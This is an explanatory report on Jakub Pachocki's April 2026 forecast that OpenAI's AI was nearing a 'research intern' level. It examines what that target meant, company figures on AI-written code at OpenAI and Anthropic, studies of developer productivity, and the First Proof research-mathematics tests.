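# Jakub Pachocki's April 2026 statement that AI is nearing the level of a research intern

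## What Pachocki said in April 2026 and what a research intern means

Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. On 9 April 2026, Redpoint Ventures' podcast *Unsupervised Learning* released an interview with him. The host asked whether OpenAI was still on course to build an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Pachocki cautiously said yes. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated AI researcher would work on broad research problems for long periods with little human direction. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target.

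Pachocki has a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Carnegie Mellon University and has worked at OpenAI since 2017. He became chief scientist in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left the post (OpenAI, 2024). Before that he was director of research and led the development of GPT-4 and of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. He knows more about OpenAI's progress than any outsider could, and he also runs the research he was describing.

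His host, Jacob Effron, is an investor at Redpoint, an early-stage venture capital fund. In CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), Effron says that OpenAI announced the targets four months earlier and that September is about six months away. This suggests they recorded the conversation in March, some weeks before its release.

### Where the two dates come from

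OpenAI announced both targets in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (the date is from a viewer's notes, *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research, safety*). The main news was the company's new corporate structure, but Pachocki and Sam Altman, the chief executive, also disclosed internal research goals. In the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Pachocki says OpenAI is planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a significant amount of computing power. For March 2028 he describes a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects".

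Pachocki said OpenAI "may be quite wrong" about the dates, and Altman told viewers that the company had "set goals and missed them miserably before". Altman then wrote in a recap on X, "We may totally fail at this goal". That line dates from the end of October 2025, more than five months before the April interview came out, though some reports of the interview present it as Altman's response to Pachocki. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes it from the recap. Unlike the later descriptions, the recap also gave a scale for these systems, which OpenAI meant to run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI.

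Viewers asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, would arrive. Pachocki answered that he no longer expected its arrival to be a single moment. Altman explained that he had named a job instead of a level of intelligence because people used "AGI" to mean too many things. He thought it was more useful to set a date for an automated AI researcher and define what that meant than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

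The choice of job also matters because a company that automates AI research can use its AI to build better AI. Researchers call the full form of this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The Information called AI that can do research to improve itself a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and singled out Pachocki's prediction as "very specific". The prediction gave specific dates but was much less specific about what would exist on those dates.

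### The machinery behind the targets

OpenAI's plan depends on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then produce prose, proofs or computer code. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. The steps it writes out are its chain of thought. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, each attempt gets a score, and the training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

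All of that depends on the score, which is why OpenAI spent years on mathematics. Pachocki told Effron that it is much easier to tell whether a model has solved a mathematics problem than whether it has written good software, and that the problems can get harder almost without limit. For a long time it was easy to see what models could not do. At first they failed at simple problems, and later they could solve those but failed at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. By the time of the interview, OpenAI's models had reached gold-medal level there. Pachocki said OpenAI was now shifting its attention to whether models are useful in real work, especially research.

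Models also use computing power after training, while they work on a task. This test-time compute grows with the length of the chain of thought and the number of attempts. In October Pachocki said it had "orders and orders of magnitude to go". He argued that models then used very little computing power on each problem compared with the value of a scientific breakthrough, and that people should accept using entire data centres for problems that really matter.

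A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is the software around it that gives it tools, repeats its attempts and checks its output. A model in a harness built for programming is called a coding agent. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the result and tries again. OpenAI's coding agent is Codex, and Anthropic, its closest rival in this market, has Claude Code. When Effron asked whether law firms or hospitals would need harnesses of their own, Pachocki said he expected much more general ones, and that Codex was already "pretty good" at things beyond coding. A research intern would depend heavily on its harness. Pachocki said some of the work on longer tasks was simply making sure that models could reach the context, files and infrastructure the job requires.

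The size of job a model can handle is usually expressed as its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. A job that takes a programmer four hours is a four-hour task even if a model does it in ten minutes. In the October livestream, Pachocki put the time horizon of the models of the day at about five hours, pointing to their results against the best contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. That figure is looser than the definition requires, because a contest consists of self-contained problems with known answers, and a model can win one without being able to finish half of all the five-hour jobs in a laboratory. Still, it gives some idea of how far OpenAI aimed to go, since three eight-hour days come to 24 hours, nearly five times as long.

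Time horizon is different from the agent-workday, a unit that OpenAI uses in its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of coding-agent running time, so it measures only activity. An agent that runs for eight hours has used one agent-workday whether it spent them on a dead end or got through a week of somebody's work.

### The answers in April

Effron opened by asking how Pachocki felt about the targets four months on. Pachocki said the big change was the "explosive growth of coding tools", and that OpenAI now used Codex "for the majority of actual coding". He saw this as "a signal that something here is on track".

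It is reasonable evidence that AI is nearing the level of an intern, since a large part of an intern's work in an AI laboratory would be writing code for experiments that someone else has designed. But the evidence is indirect, because a researcher who gives an agent forty small requests in a day, and corrects it after each one, may get most of their code from the agent even if it can't work alone for a full day.

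He then turned to mathematics, where progress on research-level problems had been a "very interesting update" for him, as had results in physics and other fields. Here he was talking about a model's ability "to provide insight", which coding statistics do not capture. He said this would have to be combined with access to infrastructure, perhaps more test-time compute than Codex was using, and a "very strong improvement in general intelligence", which he expected over the next couple of months. He broke off before reaching a conclusion and said that this was something OpenAI was "still very much planning for".

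Effron asked how OpenAI would know that it had got there, and what workflow Pachocki might look to. Pachocki said an intern differs from a fully automated researcher in how long people would leave it to work mostly on its own, or in how specific a task they have to give it. He did not expect that year to have systems that people could just tell to improve the models or to "go solve alignment" (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), though he said OpenAI might get there at some point. He was more confident about narrower technical ideas, such as a particular way to improve a model or run an evaluation differently, for which he said "we have the pieces that we mostly just need to put together".

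Pachocki did not answer the question about a test. He explained how the intern differs from the researcher, but did not say what an intern would have to do, on which tasks and how often, before OpenAI could call it finished.

OpenAI had already said much the same in October as Pachocki's remark about pieces. When a viewer asked how far OpenAI's internal models were ahead of its public ones, Altman replied that the company develops many pieces separately, each a hard-won victory, and can predict fairly well what they will do together. He said it already had "a lot of those pieces". By April Pachocki spoke as if the set was complete, at least for the narrower kind of task. If he was right, the remaining work was mostly engineering, which is easier to schedule than discovery, and it was reasonable to believe in a date six months away. But he also expected a further jump in general intelligence.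 Later in the interview he said that longer tasks depend a good deal on models becoming intelligent enough to recognise whether they are making progress, and combining the existing pieces would not obviously give them that ability.

Effron compared the idea to a recent demonstration by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, in which language models improved some small models of his own. Pachocki agreed that this was in the spirit of what he had in mind. He expected "a pretty continual evolution" from Codex as it stood, with more autonomy and longer running times, rather than a separate system called an intern.

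Asked which milestones still mattered to him, Pachocki said he now cared about whether a model could discover new things and carry out a longer research problem. He said OpenAI had already got some "minor but I think quite impactful ideas" from a model, though these were very small compared with what he expected. This fits the schedule Altman gave in October, when he thought small discoveries were plausible in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028. When Effron asked what programmers would notice over the next three to six months, Pachocki said OpenAI was "not very far from models that can work autonomously for a couple days". He said anyone who wanted to build something bigger would still have to supervise, keep the whole design in view and recognise which building blocks fit. He gave this as another difference between an intern and an autonomous researcher.

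### The headline and the transcripts

In the interview, Pachocki was forecasting what OpenAI could build from its models once it had given them better access, more computing power and another round of improvement. Business Insider summed this up as Pachocki saying that AI was close to the level of a research intern, which sounds like a measurement of the models that existed that spring. The summary is understandable, since he said half a year before the deadline that he had the pieces, and so presumably thought he was close. But his answer, "a signal that something here is on track", was guarded, though favourable.

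The written versions of Pachocki's remarks differ. The edited transcript, The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, changes that phrase to "a clear signal that we are on track", which drops most of the hedge. It also credits the useful ideas to "GPT-4.5 Pro", where CEOInterviews.AI has "GPT 5.2 Pro". The newer model is far more likely, because Altman had said in October 2025 that OpenAI would keep GPT-4.5 only until it had something much better at writing. The Transcript Desk also gives Pachocki a line of Effron's, about hoping for an insight that would impress him if it came from someone on his own team.

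The rougher transcript also has errors. It says "cutting products" where Pachocki plainly means OpenAI's coding products, and it attributes to Effron a remark about pre-training that The Transcript Desk attributes to Pachocki. Both versions still give the same sense of his main points, which are the majority of coding, the two differences between an intern and a researcher, the refusal to promise a system that could solve alignment on request, and the pieces waiting to be assembled. The choice of transcript changes only the strength of the "on track" claim.

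### One research question as two assignments

To illustrate the distinction, suppose a company's coding agent fails much more often on long tasks than on short ones. A researcher there suspects that the agent's record of its earlier steps grows too long to be useful, and thinks that replacing the record with a short summary every fifty steps would help.

An intern given this question might be asked to run the current agent on each of 200 test tasks twice, once with the full record and once with summaries. The intern would then report the success rates by task length, read twenty failures from each group and describe what went wrong. The researcher has already picked the suspected cause, the remedy, the comparison and the point at which to stop. The system still has to find the right part of a large code base, write the summariser, launch 400 runs, restart the ones that crash, check that the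 summaries really did replace the record, and write up the result. This might take a skilled person three days.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 50% of 200 tasks with the full record and on 54% with summaries. The standard error of each success rate is about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the 4-point gain could easily be luck. A good intern would report this along with the result, and the researcher would then decide whether to run a bigger test or drop the idea.

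An automated researcher would get the same question as a one-line instruction to make the agent reliable on long tasks, with no cause named. It would have to define "reliable" and come up with competing explanations. The record may be too long, training may have rewarded the agent for finishing early, or the tools may return confusing error messages. The system would have to guess which of these deserves the computing budget, notice after a week that a promising approach isn't producing results, and decide whether a 4-point gain is worth pursuing. It might well assign itself the 400-run comparison as part of the project.

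The longer assignment mostly adds the need for research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. An intern can rely on the judgment of whoever wrote the task. Mistakes also waste more time without a supervisor. If the summary idea was poor, the intern has lost three days, while a system that starts from the wrong explanation and does not notice can lose months.

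Pachocki gave two measures, length of independent work and specificity of the task, and joined them with an "or". Elsewhere in the interview he explained why he thinks they go together. A mathematics or coding problem that needs a year of work may have a perfectly clear criterion of success, but what to do on the first day is still "a pretty open-ended problem". Length creates vagueness because someone has to break the year into days. This argument is good for discovery, where nobody knows the route in advance, but weaker for long, repetitive work. Translating a large program from one programming language to another might take a person months, even with clear instructions throughout. Short tasks can also be open-ended. Deciding which of two surprising results to follow up may take an hour, and more detailed instructions would not help much. A system could run for days on the translation and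 still be an intern, so running time alone is poor evidence of progress towards the 2028 target.

### How the description changed

In October 2025 Pachocki described the intern partly by its effect, saying it would meaningfully speed up OpenAI's researchers. By March 2026 he was describing it by the size of its tasks. He told MIT Technology Review that people could delegate work to it "that would take a person a few days", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. In the April interview he added independence and specificity to the description. In September OpenAI settled on well-defined research tasks that people direct, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

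Pachocki was most concrete about his own work in the March interview. A year earlier, he had not even used autocomplete. He typed all his code by hand in Vim, an old text editor, and called himself "very pedantic" about it. Now AI was finishing experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding. He would still not let it "take the reins and design the whole thing". This is one person's experience, with no record of how many attempts failed, but he drew the same line in his April answers, letting AI carry out experiments while he kept control of the design.

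An intern is usually a beginner, but a task that takes a skilled researcher several days is not beginner's work. The comparison is accurate about supervision, because somebody else picks the problem, explains it and decides what to do with the answer.

October's wording, "meaningfully accelerate our researchers," is a claim about results, and a system could fail to meet it while meeting every later version. If a researcher needs two days to check an agent's three-day experiment, the agent has carried out a well-defined task under human direction, but the laboratory has gained very little. The later wording is easier to test, because one can give the system a task and see whether it gets done, but none of the four descriptions includes a success rate. A system that completes such a task one time in five and a system that completes it nineteen times in twenty would both fit the later wording,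 but only the more reliable one could safely be left to work unsupervised over a weekend.

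## How much of the code AI writes at OpenAI and Anthropic

When asked about the September target, Pachocki first said that OpenAI used Codex for most of its coding. People at OpenAI and Anthropic gave more exact figures during 2026, from 70% to "pretty much 100%", but these figures measure different things. Even when an agent writes every line, people make several of the decisions needed to turn a request into a finished change. Some journalists nevertheless took the figures to mean that AI models had begun to build themselves.

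### From a request to merged code

In the earlier example, an agent fails too often on long tasks. A researcher wants to replace the agent's record of earlier steps with a short summary every fifty steps, and asks a coding agent to write the summariser.

The company keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also holds the history of every change. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes how developers normally work in one, and agents work in much the same way. A developer works on a branch, a separate version of the code that can change without affecting anyone else's work. They group related edits into a commit, which has a short description and which anyone can later reverse. When the work is ready, they open a pull request to ask colleagues to review it. If the colleagues are satisfied, someone merges the branch into the main version.

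The researcher's instruction might name the record to shorten, the interval, and the tests that must still pass. The agent searches the repository for the code that stores the record, writes the summariser and runs the tests. If a test fails because another part of the program expects the full record, the agent reads the error message, changes that part too and runs the tests again. It may repeat this process dozens of times before it commits the work and opens a pull request.

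Some developers watch the agent work, approving its edits and correcting it as it goes. Others hand over the whole task and come back when the pull request is ready. Codex and Claude Code allow both. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes a model that reports its main decisions while it works, so that the user can redirect it before it finishes. AI can write 100% of the code either way, but the two approaches take very different amounts of a person's time.

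At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it merges, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the company's engineers had missed.

A human reviewer may see a problem that no test covers. For example, the summariser might do exactly what the instruction asked but discard old error messages that the agent needs later. The tests would still pass, so someone who knows what the experiment is for has to notice the omission and send the work back.

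After the summariser is merged, someone still has to answer the research question by running the comparison and deciding whether a small difference in success rates means anything. An agent can write the script that launches the runs and draws the graphs, but the researcher may use it once and never merge it. The published percentages depend heavily on whether this throwaway code is counted.

### How "pretty much 100%" became "building themselves"

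On 29 April 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column "We've been warned" listed six facts, all supposedly from the previous 60 days. One was that OpenAI and Anthropic say their most powerful coding models "are now building themselves". As evidence, the column cited Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code and had said that "pretty much 100%" of the code written inside Anthropic was AI-generated. It also cited Anthropic's line "We build Claude with Claude" and a senior OpenAI researcher's statement that he no longer wrote code by hand.

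The two personal statements were three months old by then. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported Cherny's on 29 January, along with one from an OpenAI researcher who posts on X as Roon and is presumably the person Axios had in mind. Roon wrote that AI did 100% of his coding. Cherny, replying to Karpathy, said Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, without even small edits by hand, and that the figure for the rest of the company was "pretty much 100%".

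Nolan's article also included a lower figure, which Axios left out. An Anthropic spokesperson put the AI-written share of code at 70% to 90% company-wide and about 90% for Claude Code. Cherny leads the Claude Code team, so it's unsurprising that he uses the tool more than most of his colleagues.

He also said that he had submitted 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before. In a ten-hour day, he would have about 22 minutes for each of the 27, including the time to describe the job and check the result. That much work is impressive for one person to direct, but it is weak evidence that an agent could handle an intern's longer assignments.

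The phrase "building themselves" more closely matches OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. OpenAI called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Its staff used early versions of the model to help train and launch later ones.

According to the announcement, researchers used Codex to monitor the training run, find faults in it and track patterns throughout. Codex also built applications that let them see how the new model's behaviour differed from its predecessors'. Engineers used it to adapt the harness and trace bugs that were affecting users. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of GPUs as traffic rose and fell.

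One of OpenAI's examples looks a lot like an intern's assignment. A researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex completed per user instruction. The model came up with simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, signs of progress, and pleased or annoyed replies, ran them over all the session logs, and wrote a report. The model chose how to answer a question that a person had posed, which is roughly how Pachocki divides the work between an intern and a researcher. OpenAI did not say how long this took or how many similar requests had gone badly.

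Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) rejects as an overstatement the claim, made in some headlines, that Codex had built itself. It points out that other software companies already used AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. The objection is fair, but it understates the analysis that Codex did for the research team. A week later, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*, still wrote only that models were "materially helping" to build their successors. By the end of April, Axios had dropped the word "helping", so its wording left out the people who chose what to build.

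### What each percentage counts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already said in 2025 that AI was writing 90% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Its estimate depended on which code it counted. Redwood estimated that AI wrote more like 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, but thought the share was probably closer to 90% if the count included any code that had been at all useful, such as scripts that someone ran once.

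Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at a conference held by the venture capital firm Sequoia in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of OpenAI's code, and that it was hard to know what percentage was not AI-written. As The Next Web points out, this could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines added to OpenAI's codebase, or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding work, including suggestions that a person then rewrites. Brockman's uncertainty about the remainder fits the second reading better.

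In an interview in early April, he also said that around December 2025 models had gone from being able to do roughly 20% of typical engineering tasks to roughly 80%. These figures describe the share of tasks models can do, so they could be true even at a company whose staff still wrote all the code themselves.

Anthropic has been clearer. As of May 2026, it attributed more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code to Claude, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had claimed 90% or more because they were also counting scripts and experimental code. The footnote adds that 80% may be too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's work and because other software, not people, generated some of the remaining lines.

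Later figures come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed on 26 October, a document US regulators require before a public share sale. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) took its headline figure, the share of Claude's code written by Claude, from the filing. In an amended version, Anthropic reported that Claude made more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news site.

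| Date | Who gave the figure | AI's share | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny | "pretty much 100%" | One manager's estimate for all of Anthropic | Nolan |
| January 2026 | Anthropic spokesperson | 70–90% | All of Anthropic, with no definition of code | Nolan |
| Spring 2026 | Greg Brockman | about 80% | OpenAI's code, either lines written or work involving AI | The Next Web |
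| May 2026 | Anthropic | over 80% | Lines merged into production and traced to Claude | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | over 90% | Contributions to the codebase | 金融界 |

The table does not show a consistent trend because its figures count AI-written code differently. The fall from "pretty much 100%" to 80% reflects a stricter count, and Anthropic's rise from over 80% to over 90% may be partly real and partly another change of definition. Even the strictest figure supports what Pachocki said about the majority of coding, if OpenAI resembles Anthropic. The two companies are not unusual. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn.

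### Eight times as much code, then forty-five

AI's share of the code doesn't measure whether a company is producing more. If engineers stop writing code and agents write the same amount in their place, AI's share rises to 100% but output doesn't change. Anthropic therefore also published a measure of volume. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

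Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. An agent may write 300 lines where a careful engineer would have written 80, and the longer version is harder to maintain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as without AI, half the figure for lines. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

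Some of the additional code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Customers got a more reliable service, but Anthropic didn't necessarily save four years of labour, because without Claude it would probably have left most of the errors unfixed.

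According to 金融界's report on the amended filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the 2024 average, up from eight times in the previous quarter. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the earlier one describes a "typical" engineer, while a few very large automated changes could pull up an average.

If an engineer's average daily output in 2024 counts as one unit, the total in the second quarter of 2026 was eight units. Claude wrote more than 80% of that, which leaves up to 1.6 units for everything else. If the filing's two figures use similar counts, the remainder in the third quarter could be as large as 10% of 45 units, or 4.5 units. Engineers who had mostly stopped typing code surely did not write over four times as much by hand as they had in 2024. Either Claude's true share was well above 90%, or much of the rest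 was automatically generated code, as Anthropic's footnote suggests. We can therefore learn very little about what people are doing from the last few percentage points of such a high share.

### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their working time writing code and 60% choosing experiments, waiting for them, reading results and talking to colleagues. If an agent takes over 90% of the coding and, generously, needs no supervision, the same project takes 64% of the original time, so the researcher works about 1.56 times as fast. If the agent takes over all of the coding, the speed rises only to 1.67 times the original, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before.

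The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole, a principle programmers know as Amdahl's law. Two large studies published in 2026 measured this effect in ordinary software development.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

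That last figure is close to Anthropic's, yet output by this measure had only doubled, and He and colleagues attributed only part of the increase to AI. They compared each developer with that person's own record before adopting the tools, and with colleagues whose AI use had not changed, to account for other events in the same months. Their main estimate was that AI had raised pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with practice.

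The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They could also have met it by letting bad code through, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so there was no sign of a sudden collapse in quality. Reversals are a crude test, though, because they miss bugs that nobody has found yet and code that works but will be hard to change.

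The company got its doubling partly by doing less of the most time-consuming human checking. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

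Demirer and colleagues studied later stages of the process. They combined public records from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on which developers used AI tools. The sample covered more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in ways the data didn't capture.

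The gains shrank at every stage. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, supervised agents and independent agents produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but put out only 1.3 times as many releases, the packaged versions that users can install. The researchers also found more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

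Their explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the stage before. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while human effort at the next stage stays fixed. In their model, output at the next stage is then multiplied by

[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* is how heavily the next stage depends on what it receives, and *σ* is how easily more code can replace human effort. If *σ* were above 1, plentiful code could largely make up for a shortage of reviewers. Demirer and colleagues estimated *σ* at 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3 and means that the code is of little use without the people.

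If *θ* is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Eight times as much raises it by 26%, and so does 45 times as much, because the formula caps the increase there. The calculation ignores that real companies would move people from writing code to reviewing it, but it shows why Anthropic's jump from eight to 45 times the 2024 volume need not have brought a similar jump in anything else.

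This may not fully apply to an AI laboratory. Demirer and colleagues did not cover software that companies use only internally, which includes most research code. Experiments also don't have to attract customers, and a researcher can throw away a rough script once it has produced a trustworthy number. Some of the stages that held back ordinary developers may therefore matter less. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this sort of work well.

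Both companies nevertheless report similar bottlenecks. In its September report, OpenAI describes research as a series of steps, including designing an improvement, building evaluations and infrastructure to test it, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and adding successful ideas to a main training run. Failure at any step can hold up the rest. OpenAI also expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

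Anthropic has found that human code review is now a bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, AI agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced, so employees had started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

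Anthropic has also tried to measure research more directly. In September 2026, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). For the same month, it reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code. The two percentages have different bases, so the difference between them isn't meaningful, but Anthropic plainly distinguishes writing the code from leading the work.

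Pachocki told MIT Technology Review in March that nobody at OpenAI "really edits code all the time anymore" and that people manage a group of Codex agents instead, as quoted in Hvylya's *Nobody really edits code anymore*. According to The Decoder, he added that how much the tools help depends on the person and the task. He trusted them with his weekend experiments but not with the design of a whole system.

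His podcast interview, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, suggests why he stops there. He contrasts programming contests, where a computer can score the answer, with most real programming, where quality depends on whether the abstractions are right and the code handles unusual cases. Abstractions are the concepts a programmer uses to divide a system into parts. Code with poorly chosen abstractions can pass every test at first and cause trouble months later, when someone tries to add a feature that doesn't fit. An experiment, by contrast, produces results by Monday morning, so Pachocki can find out fairly soon whether he was right to trust the agent with it.

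## The First Proof tests of research mathematics

Mathematics was for years what Pachocki calls a "North Star" for OpenAI's reasoning models, because its answers are easy to check and its problems can always get harder. In the interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he also said that skill in mathematical reasoning definitely transfers to AI research. His evidence was that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians or in other theoretical fields.

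Their careers are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who finishes a doctorate in mathematics has learned to pick a problem, abandon a bad approach and notice when a result is interesting, as well as to prove things. A model trained on stated, scored problems mostly practices proving. Still, proving and research share some skills. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists several that short benchmarks can miss, including keeping a long chain of reasoning intact, choosing the right abstractions and coping with ambiguous problem statements. An agent would need all of these to run a three-day experiment.

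The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, a general-purpose OpenAI reasoning model scored 35 of the 42 points, enough for a gold medal. It solved the first five problems and got no points for the sixth. In April 2026, Pachocki listed "solving IMO Problem 6" among the milestones OpenAI had since reached, but he didn't say which model had done it, when, or with how many attempts. In its February account of its mathematics results, OpenAI mentioned only the 35 points. Pachocki's remark is easy to believe, given what the company's models were doing by then, but solutions to the 2025 problems had been online for months, so solving the sixth problem later would mean less than solving it during the contest.

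### February 2026: ten problems and one week

Olympiad problems have short, clever solutions that a gifted teenager can find in a few hours. First Proof began as an attempt to test AI on research questions instead. In February 2026, eleven researchers posted ten statements that had come up in their own work. They had proved each one in five pages or less but had not published the proofs, so no model could have learned them in training. Everyone had a week to try the problems before the answers came out. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) calls this round an informal experiment because the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the solutions.

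OpenAI used a model that it was still training. According to Pachocki, the challenge arrived without warning, and James Lee, who led the training, started prompting the model by hand. The model soon solved Problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more by OpenAI's estimate, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4. OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later, it said that five of them (Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also believed that its answer to Problem 2 was correct, but withdrew the claim after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians examined the proof.

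The model had some human help. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* objects that suggesting strategies was strictly against the project's rules, which barred mathematical input from people. OpenAI conceded that its process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

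Picking the best of several attempts can make a large difference. A model that proves a theorem one time in five has about a 67% chance of producing at least one correct proof in five independent attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), but somebody has to recognise which attempt is correct. OpenAI relied on its own staff and outside experts for this, and was wrong at first about Problem 2. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers also found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, and could not always tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

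*Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt at the same ten problems with Aletheia, a system that writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language, then checks and revises it. The company counted six as solved, based on the majority view of the experts it consulted, who disagreed about one of the six. That is close to OpenAI's five, but each company arranged its own marking.

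One of the problems came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and he said he had seen the model come up with ideas in about an hour that he would have been proud to have in a week or two. He could remember a comparable feeling only from watching OpenAI's Dota bot invent new ways to play. He said seeing the model do this increased his sense of urgency, because he considers this kind of mathematics representative of the work that matters, or at least a precursor to it.

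Effron recalled the organisers saying that the AI solutions felt like 19th-century mathematics, with a lot of computation and little elegance. Pachocki replied that he would expect this from a system that can produce far more reasoning than a person in the same time, and that he didn't expect the style to last. He added that the model had solved at least one problem with a very nice proof, quite a bit shorter than the intended one.

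### June 2026: the organisers run the test

For the next round, the organisers set up a foundation, ran every system themselves and recruited 30 referees. They asked mathematicians for unpublished results whose proofs took up to eight pages and needed some nonstandard insight. The authors first tried their problems on several leading models, through a service that keeps no record of the questions. None solved any of the ten problems in the final set, though they had only 30 minutes for each.

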